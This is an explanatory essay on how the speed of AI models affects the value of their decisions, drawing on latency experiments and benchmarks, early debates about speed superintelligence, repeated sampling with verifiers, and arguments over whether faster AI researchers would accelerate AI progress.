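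Measuring the quality and punctuality of a model's answers separately is misleading. Suppose the answers are worth 0.2 on average and half of them arrive on time. Multiplying the two gives an expected value of 0.1 per decision. But if the on-time answers are worth 0.05 and the late ones 0.35, the system gets only half of 0.05, or 0.025.

In general, let p be the share of answers that arrive on time, and let a and b be the average values of on-time and late answers. The average value of all answers is pa + (1 − p)b. Multiplying that by p, then subtracting pa, the value actually delivered, gives the error:

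overestimate = p(1 − p)(b − a)

In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075, the gap between 0.1 and 0.025. The gap is the negative of the *covariance* between an answer's value and whether it is on time. For Haiku with reasoning, the formula gives 0.4525 × 0.5475 × 0.2002, or about 0.050. This is the difference between the 0.073 points per decision predicted from the separate averages and the 0.023 that Haiku scored under the deadline.

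Haiku without reasoning delivered about 0.048 in the same test, twice as much. This ranking may not be reliable, because reasoning did slightly better when the researchers repeated the test on 300 new cases, although late answers were again worth more than on-time ones. The default action also matters, because the same calculation would sometimes understate the advantage of reasoning if the system accepted the sample whenever an answer was late.

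### Changing the speed of one model

Barazandeh and colleagues also came close to testing a pure speed-up. They ran Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning, both at its ordinary speed and with a setting that speeds up its output for twice the price per token. With no deadline, its decisions were about equally good at both speeds. On the hardest cases, it chose the best action 88% of the time at ordinary speed and 91% at the higher speed.

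The extra speed helped mainly when the deadline fell within a window of a few seconds. At 2.1 seconds, the best of the six setups was Claude Sonnet 5.5 answering without reasoning. From four seconds on, the faster Opus was best, but by ten seconds Opus at ordinary speed had nearly caught up. These comparisons used 480 specially chosen cases collected within an hour, so the boundaries of that window are only approximate.

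A second experiment slowed down Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by raising the number of requests it handled at once on a single graphics processor from eight to 56. The processor's total output tripled, but the model generated each reasoned answer at about half the speed (17 tokens per second instead of 36). The share of reasoned answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% (57 of 72) to 1.4% (one of 72).

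Halving the speed could do so much damage because most answers had only just met the deadline. To arrive on time, an answer can have at most r(s − w) tokens, where r is tokens per second, s is the deadline in seconds, and w is the wait before the first token. With eight requests, the limit was 36 × (45 − 2), or about 1,500 tokens. With 56 requests, the wait grew to ten seconds and the limit fell to about 600. Answers averaged around 1,400 tokens in both cases, so most were within the first limit and almost none were within the second. Answers without reasoning were only seven tokens long and always arrived on time.

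Delays outside the model can also make its speed irrelevant. In another of their tests, the clock started when the measurement became available, and the software typically took 4.6 seconds to prepare and send the request. With a 2.1-second deadline, nearly every answer was late, whether or not the model had reasoned.

### Keeping up with a changing situation

Many systems keep applying their last decision until a new one arrives. For example, a call centre may use a model to pause the recording while a customer reads out her card number. If the model takes two seconds to detect that she has started, the recorder captures the first few digits, even though the model's decision was right.

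*StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) measures how much of the time a model's current decision is correct. Lin and Wang wrote eight scenarios, each with 60 updates, involving a call centre, an assembly line, a programming tool and a presentation. They averaged the results over update intervals from half a second to eight seconds. Luna, Terra and Astra are OpenAI models, and Jev is a commercial model built for quick decisions.

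| Model | Correct if time is ignored | Median latency | Correct decision in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, low effort | 99.9% | 2.35 s | 49.5% |
| Terra, low effort | 95.8% | 2.13 s | 52.1% |
| Luna, low effort | 89.9% | 2.44 s | 45.5% |
| Terra, no reasoning | 81.9% | 1.4 s | 55.5% |
| Jev | 62.4% | 0.23 s | 58.5% |
| Luna, no reasoning | 43.5% | 1.3 s | 30.9% |

Astra almost never made a mistake, but it had a correct decision in force only about half the time, less than Jev, which was wrong on more than a third of the updates. Switching off reasoning made both Terra and Luna about a second faster, but it helped only Terra, because Luna's judgement got so much worse.

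The loss from latency follows from simple counting. Suppose a model is always right but each answer takes effect L seconds late. Over T seconds, the right decision stays the same for a while, then changes, making K stretches in all. At the start of each stretch, the old decision (or none) stays in force for L seconds. If every stretch is longer than L, the total time lost is KL, so

share of time correct = 1 − KL/T

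T/K is the average length of a stretch, so the share of time lost is the latency divided by the average time the right decision lasts. At the slowest pace, with eight seconds between updates, the right decision lasted about 21 seconds on average. Astra's delay of 2.35 seconds should therefore make it wrong about 11% of the time and correct for the other 89%. Lin and Wang measured 87.5%, the highest of the six. At the fastest pace, the right decision lasted 1.3 seconds on average, so it had often changed before Astra's answer arrived.

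An imperfect model's accuracy against a clock is approximately its accuracy without one, multiplied by the share of time that a perfect model with the same delays would be correct. Jev's accuracy without a clock is 62.4%, and a perfect model with Jev's delays would be correct 93.3% of the time. Multiplying the two gives 58.2%, close to the measured 58.5%.

By the same approximation, a tenfold speed-up would make Astra about as quick as Jev, and Astra would then keep a correct decision in force around 93% of the time instead of 49.5%. Jev could never get much above 62.4%, even with no delay. In practice, faster hardware wouldn't help Astra quite that much, because its latency includes network delay.

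The ranking also depends on the pace and the task. Giving less weight to the fastest updates puts Astra and both versions of Terra ahead of Jev. Jev was much weaker in the programming scenarios than in the others. All eight scenarios are artificial, and the right decision changes more often in some real jobs than in others.

### Pairing a fast model with a slow one

An application can ask two models at once, act on the quick answer, and correct it when the slower one arrives. Lin and Wang's best pair, Astra and a fast model called Perplexity Decider, kept a correct decision in force 69.5% of the time, compared with 63.4% for Perplexity Decider alone and 49.5% for Astra alone.

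The application needs a rule for when the slow model may overrule the fast one. With one second between updates, Jev, the fast model, was correct 56.7% of the time on its own. Accuracy fell to 49.4% when low-effort answers from Terra, the slow model, could replace newer ones from Jev, because Terra's more careful answers were based on a situation that had since changed. When the application ignored outdated corrections, the pair did only as well as Jev alone.

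Adding a fast but inaccurate model to a slower, better one can make the results worse. Adding Kev-4B, a small model that was right on only 22% of updates, lowered Terra's score without reasoning from 55.5% to 43.8%. Kev-4B's wrong guesses kept replacing earlier answers from Terra that were still correct.

Lin and Wang combined separate recordings of each model instead of running the pairs live, so they couldn't see whether two models working at once would delay each other. Barazandeh and colleagues tested a similar method both on recordings and live. They asked Haiku for one answer with reasoning and one without, and used the reasoned answer if it arrived on time. On recordings, this beat the better of the two modes by only 0.008 points per decision and cost 1.78 times as much as reasoning alone. The live results, with deadlines of 2.1 and 4 seconds, were too uncertain to show whether the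 method helped.

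## Can enough speed make up for a weaker mind?

Answering sooner can't correct poor judgement like Jev's, but a model that finishes early could use the remaining time to check its answer or try again. Writers on superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human's) have argued since the 1990s about how much this could make up for a weaker mind.

### A dog that thinks a million times faster

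In *Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge (1993) calls a human-level mind that runs much faster *weak superhumanity*. He imagines a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than her jailers, and argues that over some years of her own time she would surely work out an escape. *Strong superhumanity* involves more than speed, though he finds it hard to describe. A dog's mind running at a million times normal speed would live through a thousand years in about nine hours. Vinge asks of a dog's mind running very fast, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

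Vinge clearly expects the answer to be no, but he relies on intuition. Comparing real species can't settle the matter, since dogs differ from people in far more than speed. Vinge's question may also be slightly unfair, because people learn nearly everything they know from each other. A person who spent a thousand years alone from birth, with no language or books, would probably miss most human insights too.

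### Twenty voting poodles

Four years later, in *Genius dogs*, a half-joking message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1997) argued that even dogs could perform at the level of a genius. His argument starts from the *universal Turing machine*, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed table of rules. With the right program and enough tape, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. A person with enough scrap paper, time and patience can follow the same rules by hand. If thinking is a kind of computation, she could carry out every step of a superintelligent program, and if she were fast enough, she would have the results in time to use them.

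A person would have to be very fast to match a computer step for step. If she needs ten seconds for a step that the computer does in a billionth of a second, one second of the computer's work would take her about 317 years. Even at a million times her normal speed, it would take her nearly three hours.

Bostrom proposed training 20 poodles to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw, then copying their brains into an enormous computer. The instructions would be on the simulated tape, so the dogs wouldn't have to remember them. Bored dogs make mistakes, so the 20 would vote on every step, and any dog that disagreed with the majority would get a virtual electric shock. If the dogs got bored at different times, so that each made a mistake on 5% of steps independently of the others, half or more would be wrong together only about once in 90 million steps.

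Hal Finney (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, objected that the superintelligence would be the program, not the dogs running it. In the same way, a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook doesn't understand Chinese. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997) made the same objection in a reply with the same title. Finney also pointed out that Bostrom had skipped the hard part by assuming the program existed. Anyone who had a superintelligent program could run it much better on an ordinary computer, and the interesting question was how difficult it would be to create one.

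In another reply, Anders Sandberg (1997) distinguished the ability to find good solutions from the ability to solve many problems in a given time. He thought speeding up a mind would increase only the second, and that an uploaded dog would "remain a dog, even if it lives for millennia". He is right about the dog, but speed can also improve a solution if the slower mind would eventually have reached the better one. Chess engines and grandmasters, for example, find better moves when they have more time.

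Finney restated the question to exclude borrowed programs, asking whether a person running a million times faster would be a superintelligence using only "his own native reasoning powers". He doubted it. In an earlier debate, he had argued that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long they thought. He had suggested giving an average person unlimited time on hard problems from Mensa tests. Schirner and colleagues' untimed puzzles come close to this, but people chose when to give up on each one, so we don't know what the weaker solvers could have solved with a thousand hours.

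In his answer, Bostrom (1997) conceded that only the whole system would be superintelligent, not the individual dogs. But he thought Finney's accelerated person would be a superintelligence too, provided the person was motivated, didn't go mad from the slowness of the outside world and had learned a "universal intelligence algorithm". He guessed such an algorithm might fit on the back of an envelope, and that a smart person might discover one in a few months or even an afternoon. He thought nobody had done so because the algorithm would be too slow to be useful.

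The disagreement depends largely on that guess. If a method for producing intelligence is easy to find but slow to run, speed is what's missing, but if the method is hard to find, a faster computer doesn't help until somebody has found it. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) treats hardware speed and creating the software as separate problems. In a later message to the list, Finney (1997) wrote that even an infinitely fast computer would leave open the question of how to come up with the method.

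### Can one kind of superintelligence build another?

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes speed, collective and quality forms of superintelligence. *Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's online reference, describes a speed superintelligence as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. *Quality superintelligence*, a companion entry by Pablo and Leo, defines a quality superintelligence as at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together.

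According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom thinks the three forms of superintelligence differ in their *direct reach*, the tasks each is good at, but share the same *indirect reach*, because each could eventually lead to the others. A human-level mind running a million times faster might be unable to solve a problem itself, but it could spend thousands of years of its own time designing a mind that could.

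That argument applies only to a mind able to do the designing. People already build AI systems, so a much faster person could plausibly build a better one, but Vinge's dog couldn't start. If Bostrom is right, there must be some minimum level of ability, higher than the dog's, above which speed can eventually produce quality.

The history of science gives a rough idea of what more human-level thinking achieves. In a comment on *Superintelligence 5*, a reader used lists of famous discoveries to estimate that the number of scientists grew between a thousandfold and ten-thousandfold from 1800 to 2000, while the number of significant advances per scientist fell by about as much. If so, thousands of times more thinking produced roughly the same number of major advances. The commenter blamed poor organisation, because scientists can't read or even notice most of what others find. Another reader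 replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries, and that a discovery such as general relativity can be made only once. Either explanation would make the figures a poor guide to what one very fast scientist could do, but they do suggest that insight needn't grow in proportion to the amount of thinking.

### What limited memory rules out

A mind with a fixed amount of memory has a limited number of possible states. Ten on-off switches, for example, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. If no new information comes in and each setting determines the next, a machine with ten switches must start repeating itself after at most 1,024 steps. At one step per second, that happens within about 17 minutes. A machine running a thousand times faster would go through the same settings and start repeating within about a second.

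Vinge had a similar worry about immortality, writing that after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". He also expected a merely fast mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, and three weeks at a million times normal speed is about 57,000 years of thinking. But the proof about switches doesn't support his timing, because just 300 switches have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ settings, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so a brain would never run out of states. People might well become repetitive after a few thousand years for psychological reasons, but that is a guess.

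Fixed memory limits which problems a mind can solve. Suppose a program checks whether the opening and closing brackets in a long line match. It has to remember how many are still open. With ten on-off switches for memory, it can count only to 1,023, so it will fail on a line that has 1,024 open at once, however fast it reads. If it can also keep a tally on paper, it can count higher until the paper runs out.

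Language models are in a similar position. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) points out that a model without randomness that can read only a limited length of text is equivalent to a machine with a fixed number of states. Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory and showed that, with the right prompts, it could simulate a universal Turing machine without any change to the model, but ordinary software between the model and the memory did some of the computation. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) shows that a language model can do this without such software if it can go on writing indefinitely. The paper converts a universal Turing machine into 2,027 simple rules for processing text, which the model follows using its own output as scrap paper.

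So a language model can follow any method one step at a time, as Bostrom wanted his poodles to do. But Finney's objection applies here too, because the researchers had to supply the program, and working out which method to follow is a very different ability.

### Is better thinking just faster thinking?

Some readers of Bostrom's book have suggested that quality is a kind of speed. They argue that if a person with enough paper can carry out any computation, she can eventually do whatever a better mind does, so the better mind is just quicker.

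Suppose Hana and Ivan each look up a name in a printed directory. Ivan reads from the beginning. Hana opens it in the middle, sees which half the name must be in, and repeats this with that half.

| Names in the directory | Ivan's checks, on average | Hana's checks, at most | Speed-up Ivan would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 10 | 50 times |
| 1 million | 500,000 | 20 | 25,000 times |
| 1 billion | 500 million | 30 | 17 million times |

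For any one directory, Hana's advantage is equivalent to a speed-up. But the size of that speed-up depends on the directory, and if the names are in random order, she has no advantage. If Ivan became faster, all his searches would speed up by the same factor. We can therefore tell the two kinds of improvement apart by comparing several tasks. This is also why Russell and Subramanian required a single fixed k for all sufficiently complex problems.

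Ivan could also use extra speed to look for a better method. In principle, he could write down every possible set of instructions, shortest first, and test each one until something worked as well as Hana's. This needs no insight, but it would take far too long. Suppose the method takes 100 yes-or-no choices to specify, which is less information than a long sentence contains. It is then one of about 10³⁰ possibilities, and testing them all at a trillion per second would take about 40 billion years.

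### Trying until something works

Most minds do better than testing every possibility, because some of their ideas are more promising than others. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a probability p of succeeding, independently of the rest. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% in a million attempts and 95% in three million. A mind that runs a million times faster than an ordinary one can make a million attempts in the time the ordinary mind takes to make one. A million ordinary minds working separately would do equally well, since no attempt depends on another.

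If an attempt has zero chance of success, no number of attempts is enough. Finney's claim about general relativity amounts to saying that an average person's chance is zero, whereas an optimist about speed could say it is tiny but positive. Watching average people for a lifetime wouldn't show who was right, because both would expect no successes.

Learning from failed attempts can help more than extra speed. A combination lock with six dials of ten digits each has a million combinations. Someone who guesses at random has a 63% chance of opening it within a million attempts, while someone who never repeats a failed combination is certain to open it. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, she needs at most 60 attempts.

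A contributor to the 1997 exchange who signed as The Low Golden Willow (1997) thought people already had a universal intelligence algorithm, which was to try many things, keep whatever worked best, and repeat, as natural selection and the immune system do. Finney recalled a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler to create intelligence by simulating evolution. Evolution can produce intelligent animals without any insight, but it took about four billion years, which would still be 4,000 years at a million times the speed. It also had constant feedback, because organisms that worked badly left fewer offspring.

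### When nobody can check the answer

A lock opens only for the right combination, so nobody can mistake a wrong one for it. The correct answer to many other problems is much harder to recognise. If a solver makes a million attempts, each with a chance p of being right, and has no idea which is right, choosing one at random gives her the same chance p as a single attempt.

Taking the most common answer helps only when the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. Suppose someone is right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question that tends to mislead people. If she answers it 101 times independently and takes the majority answer, she'll be right only about 2% of the time.

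A checker that occasionally passes wrong answers can also be nearly useless. If it passes every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones, the share of passed answers that are right is p / (p + f(1 − p)), where p is the share of right answers before checking. The table shows the share after checking when p is one in a million.

| Chance that a wrong answer passes | Share of passed answers that are right |
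|---|---|
| Never | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% |

Faster attempts don't change these shares, since right and wrong answers both arrive sooner. A weaker solver needs a better checker, so a very weak but very fast mind needs an almost perfect checker.

### Many attempts by a weaker AI model

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this on code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had AI models write at least 200 solutions to each of several short programming problems, ran the problems' standard tests on them, and then checked the ones that passed with a much more thorough set of tests. Weaker models' solutions were more likely to pass the standard tests and fail the thorough ones. For some models, even the solutions that passed the standard tests were right less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts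 would have let those models catch up.

Stroebl and colleagues also calculated that if a hidden bug does harm, it is often worth making only five attempts or fewer, even when computing is free. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and wrong solutions to hard problems are more likely to pass the tests. When a bug does more harm than a correct solution does good, it can be best not to use a weak model at all. These models are now old, but the limit also applies to newer ones because it comes from the tests. Mathematical proofs are an exception, because a proof-checking program doesn't accept wrong ones.

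Recent models often produce right answers that no one can pick out from the wrong ones. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a small model solved 51.8% of easy and medium problems when it gave one answer to each. When it gave 16, at least one was correct for 89.9% of the problems. On hard problems, one method of choosing among the answers closed 29% of the gap between picking the most common answer and picking a correct answer whenever the model had produced one. On another set of 441 hard problems, it closed only 13%.

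In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) had more success with 500 software repair tasks. They had GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, write eight solutions to each task. AI judges then rejected some and compared the rest in pairs, without seeing the tests used for the final score.

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, one attempt | 67.0% |
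| Eight attempts, AI judges choose | 76.4% |
| Eight attempts, always choosing a correct one if there is one | 79.0% |
| Sixteen attempts, always choosing a correct one if there is one | 79.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model (published result) | 76.4% |

With eight attempts and good judging, the weaker model matched the stronger one. This didn't save money, since a version with slightly less judging solved 76.2% of tasks at $1.10 per task, compared with $1.05 for Claude. The two results also come from different setups. Hidden tests decide the score, so some solutions counted as correct may contain bugs that the tests miss, as Stroebl and colleagues found with other code.

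Doubling the number of attempts from eight to 16 would have added only 0.2 points, even with perfect judging. In 89% of the tasks that the system failed, none of the eight attempts was correct. Sunkaraneni and colleagues call a task a *blind spot* if the model has no chance of solving it (p = 0). We can't tell from their data how many of the failures are blind spots and how many just need far more attempts, but a model eight times faster would apparently run out of useful things to try quite soon.

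Repetition can sometimes improve judging too. In another test, with a different small model, an AI judge comparing a right solution with a wrong one did only four percentage points better than chance. If it had the same small advantage on every pair and its errors were independent, a majority vote over about 1,440 comparisons would be right at least 99% of the time. But a judge that misunderstands a particular solution will probably misunderstand it again. In the main experiment, making more than three comparisons per pair helped little. Letting the weak judge see more of the surrounding code raised its advantage from four points to nine and the share of tasks solved from 67.0% to 69.6%. Another option is to combine several different judges. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) explores this and warns that a simple average lets the worst judges drag down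 the result.

The closest thing to Bostrom's poodles is a system by Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The system solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, this takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99% of moves right would fail, on average, after about 100.

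Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh copy of a small model and asked repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. This is essentially the rule that Wald's inspector used. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that the right one wins is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For a model that is right 99% of the time, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of finishing all the moves without an error. A lead of four raises this to 99% and takes only about four answers per move. The system also threw out badly formatted answers, because they were more likely to contain wrong moves, and it completed the puzzle without a mistake.

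More votes made a weak model extremely reliable here, but the researchers had divided the task into steps in advance. Voting also can't correct a step where the model usually makes the same mistake, because extra votes then make the wrong move more likely to win.

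## What could an AI that thinks far faster than people do better?

Extra attempts don't help a model that keeps making the same mistake. Most writers on very fast minds imagine a more capable one, with at least a person's abilities and thousands of times the speed. How much better it would decide depends largely on how often it has to wait for the rest of the world.

### Human minds in fast motion

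Bostrom's main example in *Superintelligence* is a *whole brain emulation*, a detailed copy of a human brain running on a computer. At 10,000 times human speed, he writes, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A dropped teacup would seem to it to take more than an hour to fall. It could not finish the thesis that quickly if the work depended on laboratory experiments, because a three-month experiment on mice would still take three months, or 2,500 years of the emulation's own time.

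The economist Robin Hanson describes an economy of emulated workers, or *ems*, in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. He expects a typical em to run about 1,000 times faster than a person, and running costs to rise roughly in proportion to speed. An employer could therefore have one em at 1,000 times human speed or 1,000 ems at human speed for about the same money. The fast em would be better for work in which each step depends on the one before.

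Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, discusses a *speed explosion*, an idea he traces to a 1985 article by Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and human-level AIs running on those computers take over the design. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total.

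In an *intelligence explosion*, by contrast, each machine designs a more intelligent one. Chalmers points out that either explosion could happen without the other, and he assumes that speed alone doesn't count as greater intelligence. In his combined example, each generation is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations, the machines would be about 1,000 times faster but only 2.6 times as intelligent, assuming intelligence could be measured on such a scale.

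Chalmers accepts that physics would stop the series before it reached infinity. Factories would slow it much earlier. If making each new generation of chips took three months, however fast the designers thought, ten doublings would take 6.5 years instead of just under four. Every later doubling would then take about three months. Speed would still grow extremely fast, but it would no longer reach infinity on a particular date.

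### Why a chip isn't a ten-million-fold thinker

Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, while a processor goes through about two billion cycles per second, ten million times as many. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres per second, while light travels at 300 million, 2.5 million times as fast.

Neither figure is enough to work out how much faster a computer could think. A neuron may combine thousands of inputs before it fires, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons working at once. A single processor cycle does far less, so a computer may need an enormous number of cycles to do what the brain does in one step.

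Counting all the computation gives a much smaller ratio. Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, suggest that a second of human thought takes between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations. An H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ per second. On that estimate, one chip could think one to ten times as fast as a person. Adding chips would help only if they could divide the work without waiting for one another.

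The speed at which language models write is also limited by how fast a chip can fetch data from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), each taking up one byte. The chip has to fetch nearly all of them for every new token. An H100 chip can fetch about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so on one H100 the model could write at most 48 tokens per second for one user. The chip would go through over 30 million clock cycles for each token.

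Reading is much faster, because the chip can fetch a parameter once and apply it to many tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in all, so the chip could read roughly 7,000 tokens per second. The table converts both limits into words, at three-quarters of a word per token.

| Activity | Typical person, words per minute | Example model, words per minute at most | Ratio |
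|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 240 | 320,000 | 1,300 |
| Writing, compared with typing | 40 | 2,200 | 54 |
| Writing, compared with speaking | 150 | 2,200 | 14 |

Companies can exceed these limits by spreading a model over several chips, though they share the chips among many users. In Barazandeh and colleagues' experiment, the much smaller Qwen3-8B wrote 36 tokens per second, or about 1,600 words per minute, while handling eight requests.

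A model that writes faster than a person doesn't necessarily think faster. Qwen3-8B wrote about 1,400 tokens of reasoning for each decision, which took roughly 39 seconds. An experienced laboratory technician might well have judged the same sample faster. The model would be much faster on a task that requires reading a thousand pages, so the ratio of its speed to a person's depends on the task.

### The parts that don't speed up

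In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest taking as long as before. If thinking makes up a share p of the time and becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 90 spent thinking and 10 spent waiting for measurements. Thinking a thousand times faster cuts the 90 days to about two hours, but the project still takes 10.1 days. That is 9.9 times as fast, and no increase in thinking speed alone could make it 10 times as fast.

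| Share of the job that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

When 90% of a job is thinking, the first tenfold speed-up in thinking brings more than half of the possible gain. A much faster mind is worthwhile only for jobs that involve almost no waiting, and few jobs that involve other people are like that. To Bostrom's emulation, a colleague who answers a question in one minute seems to take a week. A message to the other side of the world and back takes at least 0.13 seconds, which is 22 minutes of the emulation's time.

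### Can thinking replace experiments?

The writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems *thinkism*. In a 2008 essay with that title, he argued that nobody could work out how the body ages just by reading and thinking about all the published research. It would also take new experiments, and cells and patients take as long to respond as they always have.

The usual reply is that a fast mind would choose better experiments. Good planning can reduce the waiting time that Amdahl's law treats as fixed. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a day. A researcher who tests them one at a time will need about 500 days on average. She could find the right one in ten days by mixing half of the compounds together, testing the mixture, and repeating the process with whichever half contains it.

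She can do better still by giving each compound a different ten-digit number made of ones and zeros. She prepares ten mixtures, where the first contains every compound whose first digit is one, the second every compound whose second digit is one, and so on. She tests all ten on the same day, and the results give each digit of the right compound's number, so planning has cut the testing time from 500 days to one.

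Kelly is still right about that last day. She also can't manage with fewer than ten yes-or-no results, because nine can distinguish only 512 possibilities. This trick came from a better idea, which an ordinary person can have in an afternoon. A fast mind would have far more time to look for such ideas, so it should find more of them. But some questions don't allow such a trick. Finding out whether a drug helps 50-year-olds live to 100 takes decades unless researchers have an early sign they can trust, and they need long studies to know which signs to trust.

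The other common answer to Kelly is that a fast mind could simulate an experiment on a computer first. But thinking faster doesn't make the simulation run faster, just as a quick forecaster doesn't make a weather model finish sooner. Simulations also work best where people already know the rules, as in chess or bridge design. Nobody yet knows all the rules of a human cell, and the experiments are done largely to discover them.

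Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took a middle position in a 2024 essay. He imagined millions of copies of a very able AI working 10 to 100 times faster than people, and guessed that they could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Amodei is optimistic about AI and has a commercial interest in it, yet he expected only about a tenfold gain in a field that relies heavily on experiments.

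### A company with a week to do a year's work

Fast thinkers should be better suited to AI research than to biology, because AI experiments are computations. Greenblatt and Lifland ask how badly AI research would suffer if the researchers were slower. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total amount of computing.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
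| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Mixed | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is an imagined company whose AI researchers work 50 times faster than people, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to make the progress SlowCorp makes in a week. If so, they argue, AutomatedCorp should outpace NormalCorp by a similar factor, and they put the gain at around 20 times.

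Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be hopeless but that AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why human researchers happen to work at just the speed beyond which going faster hardly helps. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because AutomatedCorp also has 50 times as many researchers and much better ones. Even with all three advantages, the guess is a 20-fold gain, well below the 50-fold increase in speed alone.

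The gain from AutomatedCorp may be smaller than the loss from SlowCorp, partly because a week is a short time for people, who need some of it just to get started. Greenblatt and Lifland also give the example of a farmer who uses land and water to grow wheat. Losing 99% of the water would ruin the crop, but having a hundred times as much wouldn't help much. They doubt that AI research is like this, because the computing power available for it grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years to 2025 and researchers kept finding good uses for it.

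A reader commenting on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* answers that the scarce input may be experiments close to the size of the largest current models. Those models grew along with the computing supply, so the number of such experiments may not have grown at all. The reader doubts that researchers could have developed today's reasoning models by experimenting only on models as weak as 2019's GPT-2. Greenblatt replies that the fast researchers could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size. He estimates that this might set them back by a bit over four years' worth of algorithmic progress, which they could soon make up if they worked 20 times faster.

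### How far thinking can stand in for computing

Economists would call this a disagreement about the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In the table, research initially depends equally on thinking and experiments, and only the amount of thinking grows.

| Elasticity | Progress with 50 times as much thinking | Progress with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
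| 0.25 | 1.26 times faster | 1.26 times faster |
| 0.5 | 1.96 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 0.8 | 4.5 times faster | 16 times faster |
| 1 | 7.1 times faster | No limit |
| 2 | 16 times faster | No limit |

Amdahl's law corresponds to the row with an elasticity of 0.5. Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on progress, but the ceiling rises steeply as the elasticity approaches 1, so a small measurement error near 1 greatly changes the estimated ceiling.

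Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The results were inconclusive, according to a later paper that both co-wrote. Four companies over ten years provide very little data, and none of them has had researchers who think 50 times faster than people.

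Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that a shortage of computing power probably wouldn't stop a rapid acceleration at first, though it could later. One of his reasons is that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. This works only if experiments that use little computing power remain informative, which Greenblatt and his reader disagree about.

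### Does AI progress feed itself?

Faster AI researchers might also build better ones, which would speed up the work again. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether this loop is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips.

They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. By their figures, doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points. They also assume that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points therefore has to double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point.

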